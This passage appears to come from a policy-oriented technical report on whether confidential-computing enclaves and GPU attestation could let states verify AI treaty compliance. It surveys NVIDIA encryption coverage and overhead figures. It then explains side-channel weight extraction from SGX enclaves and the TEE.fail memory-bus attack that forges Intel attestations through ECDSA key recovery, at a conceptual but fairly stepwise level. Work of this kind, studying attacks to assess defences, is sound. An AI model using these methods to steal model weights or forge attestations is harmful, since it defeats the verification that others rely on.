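| Location | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's private memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | In the protected domain, method unclear |
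| Link between host and GPU | Data encrypted, some control information plain | Data and commands encrypted | In the protected domain, method unclear |
| Links between GPUs | Plain | Encrypted | In the protected domain, method unclear |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | Plain, with outside access blocked | Probably plain, with outside access blocked | "Protected", but possibly not encrypted |
| GPU's caches and cores | Plain | Plain | Plain during computation |

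The control information on the host link is mainly the queues that hold commands for the GPU. On the H100, NVIDIA encrypts each command's contents but not the headers that show its place in the queue. An observer can learn something about the GPU's work from these headers and from the timing of transfers.

NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU that can join an enclave directly, with encryption hardware on the link replacing the bounce buffers. Both the host and the GPU must support this. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell, and that the Linux kernel gained its first support for link encryption only in February 2026. A treaty should therefore specify which mode the machines run in, since a chip may have hardware that its software does not yet use.

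Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory in the GPU package that hold the weights while the model runs. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, says on its blog that HBM is not encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted boundaries omits HBM.

NVIDIA's release notes support Tinfoil's version. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, encrypts its traffic with external memory chips, but the entry for the B200 has no such statement. NVIDIA seems unlikely to announce memory encryption for one product and forget to mention it for the other, so the B200 probably only blocks outside access to HBM, as the H100 does. This inference rests on an omission, but a government negotiating a treaty could ask NVIDIA directly whether the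 B200 encrypts its HBM.

The difference is probably due to where the memory sits. An attacker can reach the wires to external memory chips on a circuit board, but would have to open the GPU's package to reach the wires to HBM. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Gu and colleagues consider them technically hard and likely to destroy the chip. The published attacks on GPU hardware that they list use software or electromagnetic emissions instead.

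A state that owns thousands of GPUs could accept ruining a few. B already has the weights, so reading HBM would mainly reveal A's test questions. Writing to HBM would be more useful to B, because B could change the model after the attestation. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to an H100 or B200, and doing it across a working data centre would be far harder than doing it once in a laboratory. Even so, A would have to rely on inspections or seals for the HBM, because attestation would not reveal tampering there.

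NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes a single security domain for Rubin that covers 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them. NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". This could mean that the GPU encrypts its memory or only that it blocks outside access to it, and a treaty's drafters would need to know which.

### Why the cores compute on plain data

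Even if NVIDIA encrypted HBM, the GPU would still have to decrypt the data before using it. Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Standard encryption is designed to remove any usable relation between the numbers it encrypts, so if a GPU multiplied the encrypted form of 3 by the encrypted form of 4, the result would not decrypt to 12.

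Homomorphic encryption lets a computer without the key combine two encrypted numbers and get the encrypted form of their sum or product. The computer could in principle run an entire model this way and return an encrypted answer that only the user could read. Neither the owner of the machine nor someone with a probe inside the GPU would see anything useful.

Homomorphic encryption is slow. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it can make operations take up to 10,000 times longer and data up to 10,000 times larger. Even small image-recognition networks take minutes to run. Without confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid's B200 GPU ran a 9-billion-parameter model at about 4.5 milliseconds per step, with each step producing one token for each user. If that were 10,000 times slower, a step would take 45 seconds and a 500-token answer more than six hours.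 The factor of 10,000 is an upper figure, and better methods could reduce it. But even with a hundredfold slowdown, a data centre would need a hundred times as many chips to provide the same service.

Chrapek and colleagues say that secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute together without showing each other their inputs, has similar practical problems. They conclude that enclaves are currently the only workable way to protect language models while they run. Their comparison is about protecting companies from cloud providers, and they concede that enclaves lack the formal guarantees of cryptographic methods.

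### The measured cost

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic, since the cores work on unencrypted data as usual. The slowdown occurs when data or commands cross an encrypted link, so its size depends on the workload and the software. Published figures range from almost nothing to 87%, the highest penalty that Asad and Grunseid cite for unpatched software under heavy load.

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on an H100 and found that confidential mode reduced its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second, by 4–8%. The loss shrank as the batches of requests and the prompts grew. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss when three models of 7–8 billion parameters took turns on one H100. Whenever the machine switched models, it had to send the new weights across the encrypted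 link. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the machine finished about half the requests in time in confidential mode, compared with 70% without it.

Asad and Grunseid measured eight B200s on one server, with and without confidential mode and with everything else unchanged.

| GPUs | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
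|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% less throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Three 7–8-billion-parameter models taking turns | 31–41% less throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Usually under 2%, at worst 6.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
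| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | The same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

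The gap between 39% and nearly nothing on a single B200 comes from software. SGLang, a program for serving language models, normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU begins the next step. In confidential mode, the standard version had to wait for the copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removed almost all the delay.

Encryption also delays commands. The host starts each small piece of work on the GPU with its own command, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, another serving program, each step needed about 185 commands. That should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 milliseconds they measured. With every command sent separately, the same model lost 48% of its throughput. Recording the commands once and replaying them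 together reduces the delay. In an artificial test with 181 commands, this cut the confidential machine's step time from 2.41 times the ordinary machine's to 1.04 times.

Software can't remove all of the slowdown when a model is split across several GPUs. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and on Blackwell the hardware encrypts this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of the links between GPUs by 10–18% and that small messages took about four times as long to arrive. The exchanges are heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so the average slowdown per token is smaller for long answers. Training requires large exchanges at every step, which explains why it slows down more than inference.

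These figures come from a confidential computing company, and its headline overhead of 1–3% applies to well-configured systems producing long answers. Its summary of training overhead, "10 to 13%", leaves out the 24% for 8-bit training. But the paper reports bad results as well as good ones, and its paired tests are more reliable than comparisons between different machines. Even the worst slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured while serving a model, about twofold, is well below the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues expected for audits on confidential GPUs. The slowdown is unlikely to stop two states from using this technology.

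Loading weights onto the GPU remains slow in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from host to GPU, compared with 51.6 outside confidential mode, although another of their tests reached about 10. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about half a minute to load instead of about two seconds. The delay hardly matters for a data centre that runs one agreed model for months, but it would slow down an audit that tested many models one after another.

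In confidential mode, NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools so that they can't become side channels. This would prevent A from using them to check whether the GPU's activity looked like the agreed workload.

### Attesting many GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, and the first confidential mode for the H100 allowed only one per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode in which one confidential virtual machine controls eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. A can therefore check a whole eight-GPU server, provided B assigns exactly these GPUs and switches to a single virtual machine.

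To keep this mode fast, NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who intercepted the traffic might read or alter it. During normal use it consists mostly of intermediate results, which can contain information about users' prompts and A's test questions. By altering these results, B might change the model's answers while every attestation stayed valid. The wires are inside the server but outside the GPU packages, so they are easier to reach than HBM. B might still find it difficult to intercept traffic this fast.

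Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while a virtual machine is running. This matters for long runs because, as NVIDIA's release notes warn, an attacker could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the keys. To get new keys, the operator has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. A treaty could require regular restarts, which would also produce a new launch measurement and clear out anyone who had broken into the running system.

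Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, but the software arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, according to NVIDIA's release notes, each confidential virtual machine could still use only one B200. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted links. They describe a verifier that checks the host's report together with a GPU attestation report, but they tested only performance, not the attestation. Their results show that confidential Blackwell servers run at a practical speed, but not how reliably a remote party can check all eight GPUs.

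Rubin is meant to extend the protected domain to a full rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA claims they will run nearly as fast as they would without encryption, but Hopper and Blackwell both needed software updates before their multi-GPU modes worked as planned. A single breach of the shared domain could also expose data from all 72 GPUs.

None of these modes gives A a single report for an entire data centre. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs, A would have to check 1,250 eight-GPU servers or about 139 Rubin racks. The agreed program would also need to check every other machine's attestation before sending it data, since otherwise B could connect an unapproved server to the group. Software can automate these checks, so the number of reports is not a serious obstacle.

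Large training runs across many machines usually let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA blocks this in confidential mode on current systems, so data travelling between the GPU and the network has to pass through the host's processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this detour slows training. Their 10–24% overhead for training applies to a single server, so it is a poor guide to a run on thousands of GPUs. Models that fit on one server avoid the detour, and MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters, ran well on four B200s.

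As with host processors, an inventory of GPU identities would let A notice one GPU's attestation appearing in several places. It would not reveal an unlisted GPU, which B could run with confidential mode off.

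## Recovering a network's weights from an Intel enclave by watching its memory accesses

The host's software decides when the enclave behind a confidential GPU runs and which memory it gets. Encryption hides the contents of that memory but not the order in which the program accesses it. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that this order can be enough to work out a neural network's weights. The attack on an Intel SGX enclave used only software on the same machine, and it did not require decrypting any memory or seeing the network's outputs.

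The attacker has administrator rights on the machine, as B would in its own data centre. The attacker also knows the program's code and the network's architecture (its layers, the number of neurons in each and their activation functions) and can send the network any input. Only the weights and biases are secret. It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the code, since both states in a treaty would have read the program.

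### Why the path depends on the input

A neuron adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the result through an activation function, which lets the network learn relations more complicated than straight lines. Several common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, use the exponential eˣ.

Ordinary maths libraries take shortcuts when they compute eˣ. The function stops early if *x* is above about 88.72, because the result is too large for a 32-bit number (an overflow), or below about −103.97, because the result is too close to zero to store (an underflow). Between these thresholds it chooses among several methods depending on the size of *x*. The version in Intel's SGX library has 11 cases in all. An overflow takes 17 processor instructions and an underflow 18, while an ordinary result takes many more. Anyone who can count the instructions can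 therefore tell which range the sum *x* fell into.

The operating system can watch an enclave's memory accesses because it manages the enclave's memory, in pages of 4 kilobytes. If it temporarily withdraws a page, the enclave's next attempt to use that page causes an error that the operating system handles. The error reveals when the enclave uses the page, but not how many instructions it runs there. An attacker can count them with SGX-Step, a research tool that interrupts the enclave after every instruction (known as single-stepping).

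The attacker gets a list of pages in the order the enclave visited them, with the number of instructions it ran on each visit. In the network that Spielman and colleagues studied, the exponential function was on a different page from the code that called it, so the trace showed a separate visit for each neuron. The counts are exact, so the attacker does not need to average over many runs.

### From a crossing point to a weight

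Take a neuron with a single input *x*, a secret weight *w* and a secret bias *b*. Suppose its activation function changes path when the sum *wx* + *b* passes 0, and again when it passes 1. The attacker tries different inputs and closes in on each crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. If the path changes at *x* = 1.5 and again at *x* = 2, then

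1.5*w* + *b* = 0
2*w* + *b* = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5*w* = 1, so *w* = 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2. The first equation then gives *b* = −3.

A real neuron has more inputs, so the attacker needs one equation for each weight and one for the bias. To get each equation, the attacker sets all the inputs but one to small random numbers and varies the remaining input to find a crossing point. The equations must use at least two different thresholds, because if they all had 88.72 on the right-hand side, a neuron with weights of zero and a bias of 88.72 would satisfy them all.

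Before searching, the attacker finds the sign of each weight by making one input very large. An overflow means the weight is positive, and an underflow means it is negative. The attacker needs the sign because the exponential function takes the same number of instructions for some positive sums as for the matching negative ones.

### What the attack recovered

The main target was a small network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. It ran on TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's machine-learning software for very small devices. The 100 neurons in the first layer have 1,100 weights and 100 biases, and the team recovered all 1,200 values. The number of runs in the table is 12 equations × 100 neurons × the number of search steps, excluding the initial search for signs.

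| Search steps per equation | Runs of the network | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18,000 | 27% | About 15,600% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 30 | 36,000 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

The attack's average error was below 1% with 20 runs per parameter, but at least one value was still wrong by a factor of several. The team suspects rounding problems in neurons with very small weights, and three extra equations per neuron cut the largest error by 28% at 25 steps. The paper gives the final precision as five decimal places in one passage and three in another, and the errors in the table fit three better. Even a somewhat imprecise copy could be useful, since many networks still work well with weights rounded to 8 bits.

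In an example log, the attack completed 1,439 runs in 953 seconds, or about 1.5 per second. At that rate, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours. Older attacks that recover a network's parameters from its answers need about 100 queries per parameter and require access to the probabilities the network assigns to each answer. The comparison is rough because those attacks targeted networks that sort inputs into categories.

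The attack is much less effective beyond the first layer. The attacker cannot set a second-layer neuron's inputs directly, and must calculate which inputs to the whole network would produce the desired values. Often no such inputs exist. A sigmoid neuron, for example, only outputs values between 0 and 1, so the next layer's sums rarely come close to 88.72.

Spielman and colleagues tried this on a second network, which multiplies two numbers and has two layers of sigmoid neurons. They recovered the first layer by using shortcuts in the sigmoid function's code instead of those in the exponential. For one neuron in the second layer, which had only five unknowns, they found 35 sets of inputs that reached a threshold, but they couldn't solve for the weights because they didn't know whether the sum was positive or negative at each threshold.

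### The affected libraries

The team also inspected the code of widely used machine-learning libraries for activation functions whose path depends on the input.

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, optimised for size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
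| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on ordinary processors | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

The full attack ran only on TensorFlow Lite Micro, so the other leaks in the table are weaknesses in the code for which weight recovery has not been demonstrated. The first two rows differ only in the compiler's settings. ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without optimisation, the compiler produced a jump that the processor takes in only one of these cases, and single-stepping can detect the one-instruction difference. With optimisation, which nobody had chosen for security, it produced an instruction that handles both cases the same way.

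PyTorch's softmax is a more serious problem for attestation. The underlying library uses a leaky version if the processor lacks certain fast instructions. An SGX enclave normally has to get this information from the operating system. B could falsely report that the instructions are missing, which would make the enclave use the leaky version. The measurement would stay the same because the measured program contains both versions.

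Attackers can also single-step newer enclaves that protect whole virtual machines. *SEV-Step* (2023) presents a tool for doing this on AMD's SEV, and other researchers have done it on Intel's TDX. Spielman and colleagues expect their method to work on both, but they tested it only on SGX.

### Other routes to the weights

An attacker who doesn't know a network's architecture may be able to recover it first. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also single-stepped SGX enclaves, but measured how long each instruction took. Different kinds of layer call different functions, each with its own pattern of delays. The attack recovered architectures with 97.3% accuracy for networks built with the Darknet library, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. It supplies information that Spielman and colleagues had to assume, but doesn't recover the weights.

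AMD's memory encryption creates a different leak because it is deterministic. If a program keeps a running sum at one address and the next product is zero, it writes the same sum again and the ciphertext doesn't change. A hypervisor that can read the ciphertext can detect this without decrypting it. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such repetitions to steal a network's functionality.

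The repetitions reveal too little to calculate each weight. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to turn the record of repetitions into weights for a substitute model. The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task. For a yes-or-no question, one run of the victim network is enough. The team generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, and the substitutes achieved 77–97% accuracy on test data.

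These substitutes are not copies of the original weights, and the tasks were much narrower than a chatbot's. When the victim network sorts inputs into an unknown number of categories, the method builds a separate yes-or-no model for each category. A language model selects each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, so the method would need tens of thousands of substitutes.

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that AMD has confirmed SEV-SNP is vulnerable to the ciphertext attack that HyperTheft builds on. B would need a hardware probe on later AMD processors that hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, a feature listed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Park and colleagues note that an attacker would also need a probe on SGX, where even an administrator cannot read the ciphertext.

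The third route uses Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit built into recent server processors to multiply matrices for AI. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX works faster when the numbers include zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 processor cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all of them were.

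To find out which weights are zero, the THOR attacker sends the network a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then the reverse pattern, and times both. A zero input saves time only if its weight is non-zero, because otherwise the product is zero anyway. The slower pattern therefore tends to pair more non-zero inputs with non-zero weights. By repeating this with many random patterns, the attacker can tell which inputs affect the timing and therefore have non-zero weights. Dizani and colleagues identified the zeros among 64 weights in 50 minutes without error.

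THOR does not reveal the values of the other weights, and the network it attacked had only one layer. At a rate of 64 weights in 50 minutes, attacking an 8-billion-parameter model would take nearly 12,000 years on one machine. Dizani and colleagues argue that SGX would not stop the attack, because an enclave uses the same matrix unit with the same timing. This is plausible, but they don't describe testing it inside an enclave.

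THOR's attacker, unlike the others, needs no administrator rights. It runs as an ordinary program on the same server, sends inputs to the model and times the replies. Under a treaty, A could do the same if its test software ran on the same server as B's model, so B would have reason to limit how precisely A's software can measure time.

### Leaks of prompts and test questions

Weight theft matters when a model runs on a computer that its owner doesn't control, for instance if B's model runs in A's data centre or in a third country. If the model runs in B's own data centre, the secrets at risk are A's test questions and possibly A's test code.

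The clearest demonstrated attack on prompts is still TDXRay, which monitored the tokenizer's memory accesses. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory it reads depends on what the user typed. Tokenization typically runs on the host processor before any data reaches the GPU, so the GPU's protections do not prevent this attack. Repeated ciphertexts can also expose a network's inputs and weights.

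Performance counters can also leak information. They count processor events, such as branches taken or data missing from the cache, mainly so that programmers can find slow code. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) cites an attack named CounterSEveillance, in which Gast and colleagues found that SEV-SNP still exposed up to 228 of these counters to the hypervisor. A hypervisor that reads them while a confidential virtual machine runs can infer what the program is doing, which can reveal a secret if the program branches on it. The finding applies to programs in general, and nobody in these accounts used the counters to recover a language model's weights.

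*Lost in the Pages* shows that memory-access patterns can reveal code written in WebAssembly, a portable program format, when it runs under SEV-SNP. The Cambridge audit prototype keeps the auditor's code secret from the developer, but encryption alone might not be enough if the developer also ran the host.

The evidence for GPUs is weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the host's driver and the processor that manages an H100. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could sometimes tell a large transfer from a small one. The unencrypted headers in the command queue can also reveal the type of command. These leaks show what kind of work the driver is doing, but the team did not recover weights or prompts from them.

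An attacker can also change some of the unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could alter the markers that show which command comes next, making the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. An attacker might also fake the unprotected signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory, although the team did not show that this would expose anyone's data. Earlier researchers reconstructed whole models from traffic on the link between processor and GPU, before NVIDIA encrypted that traffic.

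### The case that matrix arithmetic leaks little

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a program that multiplies matrices reads every weight in a fixed order. The processor visits the same addresses and runs the same instructions whether a weight is 0.3 or −7. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had therefore generally considered weights inside enclaves safe from the usual side channels. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) makes the related argument that extracting weights from physical measurements of power use is harder than people think.

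The multiplication itself uses the same addresses and instructions whatever the weights are. Spielman and colleagues instead recovered the weights from the activation function that follows it, where the program's path depends on the sum. HyperTheft and THOR do exploit the arithmetic. HyperTheft uses repeated ciphertexts and THOR uses the time saved on zeros, and neither leak requires the program to change its path.

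The argument is still fairly strong for large language models. Spielman and colleagues could feed their networks any number and move it smoothly towards a threshold. A chatbot's user can only send text, which the program converts into vectors from a fixed list. Most language models also rescale the numbers before each layer, which Spielman and colleagues expect to defeat their fast search. At 20 runs per parameter and 1.5 runs per second, an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than 3,000 years on one machine, even if a large model ran as quickly as their small one and the method worked on every layer. A state could use thousands of machines, but it would still need a way to recover the weights of the deeper layers.

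None of this protects prompts. The tokenizer is not matrix arithmetic, so its memory accesses can vary with the text. Some language models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, so which weights the machine reads depends on the text too. The published results suggest A should worry more about its test questions than B should about a frontier model's weights.

### Constant-time code and its limits

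Cryptographic programmers have dealt with such leaks for decades by writing constant-time code, in which neither the instructions nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. An ordinary version of ReLU, for example, checks whether *x* is positive and takes one of two paths. A constant-time version computes a number *m*, which is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 if not, and always returns *m* × *x*. For the exponential, the program would do the full calculation every time and then choose between the result and the overflow value.

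This does not have to be slow. Fast maths libraries use vector instructions, which process many numbers at once and work best when all the numbers follow the same path through the code. Such code often avoids branches already, which explains why TensorFlow on ordinary processors did well in the survey. Much of the work is in checking every version of the software and every compiler setting, as the two results for ReLU illustrate.

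Cryptographic code is much easier to check than inference code. An encryption routine is short, changes rarely and handles a few keys in a known format. Its programmers can mark the key as secret and follow it through every step. In an inference program, the weights and the prompt affect almost every number the program computes. One call may pass from PyTorch through a maths library to the operating system's standard library, and each may have different versions for different processors. Developers update these programs often, mainly to make them faster. Dizani and colleagues consider constant-time techniques often unsuitable for AI software because the extra work takes time and power.

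Constant-time code also relies on the hardware. AMX takes longer to multiply some numbers than others, even when the program runs the same instructions. Dizani and colleagues found that the difference is clearly measurable only when the unit has been idle, so they propose keeping it active while an enclave runs. This raised power use by 2.59% to 12.33%. A busy AI server might keep the unit active anyway.

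Repeated ciphertexts can leak secrets from constant-time code in another way. Such code often writes to an address whether or not the value there needs to change, so that the write reveals nothing. But if the value stays the same, the ciphertext does too, so an observer can tell whether the value changed. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues developed a tool that finds this weakness automatically in cryptographic software. A treaty's inference program would need similar checks over far more code.

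### Defences around the program

Padding makes different cases look alike, for example by extending every prompt to one of a few standard lengths or by delaying small transfers until they take as long as large ones. Gu and colleagues recommend constant timing or random delays for the GPU's management traffic, and encryption for its headers. Padding wastes work and slows replies. If B can single-step the enclave, padding the time is not enough, because the pages the enclave visits must match as well.

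Batching processes several users' requests together, so the total time reveals less about any one of them. AI services already do this for efficiency, and it adds little more than a short wait for other requests to arrive. Batching wouldn't have stopped Spielman and colleagues, because their trace showed each neuron's calculation separately. Also, in a test run by A, every request in the batch might belong to A.

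Intel's AEX-Notify is a partial defence against single-stepping. It lets an enclave respond to interruptions by loading the pages it needs in advance, which prevents the attacker from counting instructions. It works only on recent processors and only if the program turns it on. The operating system can still learn which pages the enclave uses, so Spielman and colleagues do not consider it a complete fix. Disguising the memory addresses slows programs down too much for most uses.

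Companies that sell enclave services rely heavily on controlling the machine. In *What About Side-Channels?*, Drean (2025) writes that Tinfoil, the company he co-founded, uses dedicated machines and doesn't let customers run code on them. It never shares a processor core between programs that must be kept apart, and it regularly replaces the keys that protect its connections. Drean argues that limiting the number of requests also helps, because an attacker needs thousands of samples to learn anything from one request.

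Dedicated machines keep out other customers but don't protect A from B, which would own the machines and control the software that runs the enclaves. Rate limits also help less against a host that can single-step the enclave, because an exact trace may need no averaging. Replacing keys is more useful. In the Cambridge prototype, the enclave creates a new key at every start, so B couldn't restart it and replay A's encrypted questions to collect more traces.

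Drean suggests going further and attesting all the code on the machine, including the host's, which would suit a treaty better. He says this would prevent even Tinfoil from carrying out most side-channel attacks. If A and B agreed on the hypervisor as well as the AI program, A could check that the measured hypervisor contained no single-stepping tool and did not read the performance counters. Both states would then have to review the hypervisor and every update to it, and a bug in it could give B back the control it had given up. B's technicians would still have access to the wires between the processor and its memory.

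## TEE.fail: forging attestations with a probe on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the wires between a server's processor and its memory. It works on DDR5, the type of memory module in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor turned on. The researchers used it to obtain a key for forging Intel attestations, so a verifier could accept a report about an enclave that did not exist.

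The attacker needs access to both the hardware and the operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, fitted an interposer to one memory module and recorded the traffic with an old logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and consider it within reach of a hobbyist.

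The probe could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel's enclaves require a server with at least eight modules and sixteen channels. The team therefore modified the operating system's kernel to store the enclave data it wanted on the probed module. The modified kernel also paused the enclave at chosen moments and made it fetch data from memory, because the probe cannot read data in the processor's cache. An outside thief would have to break into the building and take over the server's software, but B would already control both.

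The team's targets included blockchain services, many of which let anyone run a server for them as long as it presents a valid attestation. The operators may be anonymous and could profit by cheating. This arrangement resembles a treaty more than an ordinary cloud contract does, because the party with physical access to the machine is also the one under suspicion.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

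TEE.fail exploits the deterministic memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's server processors, in which the ciphertext depends only on a secret key, the address and the data. The made-up example below shows what a probe captures when a program writes to memory four times.

| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 8f2c |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | b713 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 8f2c |
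| 4 | 200 | 5 | 41d0 |

The observer sees only the addresses and the ciphertext. The third write matches the first, so the program must have stored the same value again. If the observer knows from the program's code that the first value was 5, the third must be 5 too. The fourth write stores the same value at a different address, so its ciphertext is different.

For most data this reveals little, since a block can hold too many possible values to list. But it is dangerous when a program picks from a few known values and the choice depends on a secret. The observer can then build a dictionary of ciphertexts and look up each choice without finding the encryption key.

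### From a one-time number to the private key

Intel's attestations use a common signature method called ECDSA. The signer has a private key *d* and picks a new random number *k* for each signature. The message has a hash *h*, and *n* is a large number that is fixed for everyone. The signature consists of two numbers. The signer computes the first, *r*, from *k* by multiplying a fixed point on a curve by *k*. The second is

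*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k* modulo *n*

"Modulo *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. Anyone who receives the message and its signature knows *h*, *r*, *s* and *n*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*. If *k* leaks, the equation gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* modulo *n*

If *n* = 17, *h* = 4, *r* = 7, *k* = 3 and *s* = 13, then *d* = (13 × 3 − 4)/7 = 5. Putting 5 back into the signing formula gives (4 + 7 × 5)/3 = 13, which matches *s*. In practice *n* has 78 digits, so nobody can find *d* by trying every value, but the formula still recovers it from one signature, and a longer key would not prevent this.

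TEE.fail gets *k* from the multiplication that produces *r*. To save time, the program prepares a small table of multiples of the fixed point and processes several binary digits of *k* at once. With two digits at a time, the table has four entries, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 times the point. If *k* were 13, or 1101 in binary, the program would look up entry 3 for the digits 11, multiply it by four, and add entry 1 for 01, giving 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 times the point. The team built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries. An observer with this dictionary can recognize entry 3 followed by entry 1 and read off 1101.

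### Forged reports and a borrowed GPU

On Intel's servers, two enclaves written by Intel produce the attestations. The first, the quoting enclave, creates an attestation key and signs reports with it. The second signs that attestation key with the machine's provisioning certification key, which Intel has certified. Both SGX and TDX depend on this second enclave, which is an ordinary SGX enclave, so its data passes over the same memory bus as everything else.

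Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key by observing a single signing operation. They then created an attestation key, signed it with the provisioning key, and could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The provisioning key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, which means the machine has all current security fixes. A verifier that required this status would therefore have accepted the forgeries.

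The forger fills in every field of the report. Even if the measurement were a row of zeros, which no real program would have in practice, Intel's check would return "UpToDate", because it covers only the signature, the certificates and the machine's security version. The verifier has to compare the measurement with the expected one. B would therefore enter the measurement that A expects, and A would see nothing unusual.

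According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, TEE.fail extracted the complete provisioning key on Intel TDX, but on AMD's SEV-SNP it only made the older ciphertext attacks possible again. AMD's attestation key belongs to the separate security processor. The team instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. Its code was constant-time, but the repeated ciphertexts revealed the keys.

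A stolen signing key of this kind can still undermine a genuine AMD report. Many systems tie the encrypted connection to the enclave by including a hash of the enclave's connection certificate in the report. Sakurai points out in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that an attacker can pose as the enclave if the certificate's private key leaks. B could then show A a genuine AMD report but answer A's messages from another machine.

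Chuang and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's confidential computing through Dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs inside TDX. They passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without enclave protection. The attack worked because the GPU check depends on the host's report, which the team had forged without needing to break the GPU or its keys.

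### What key release hands to a forger

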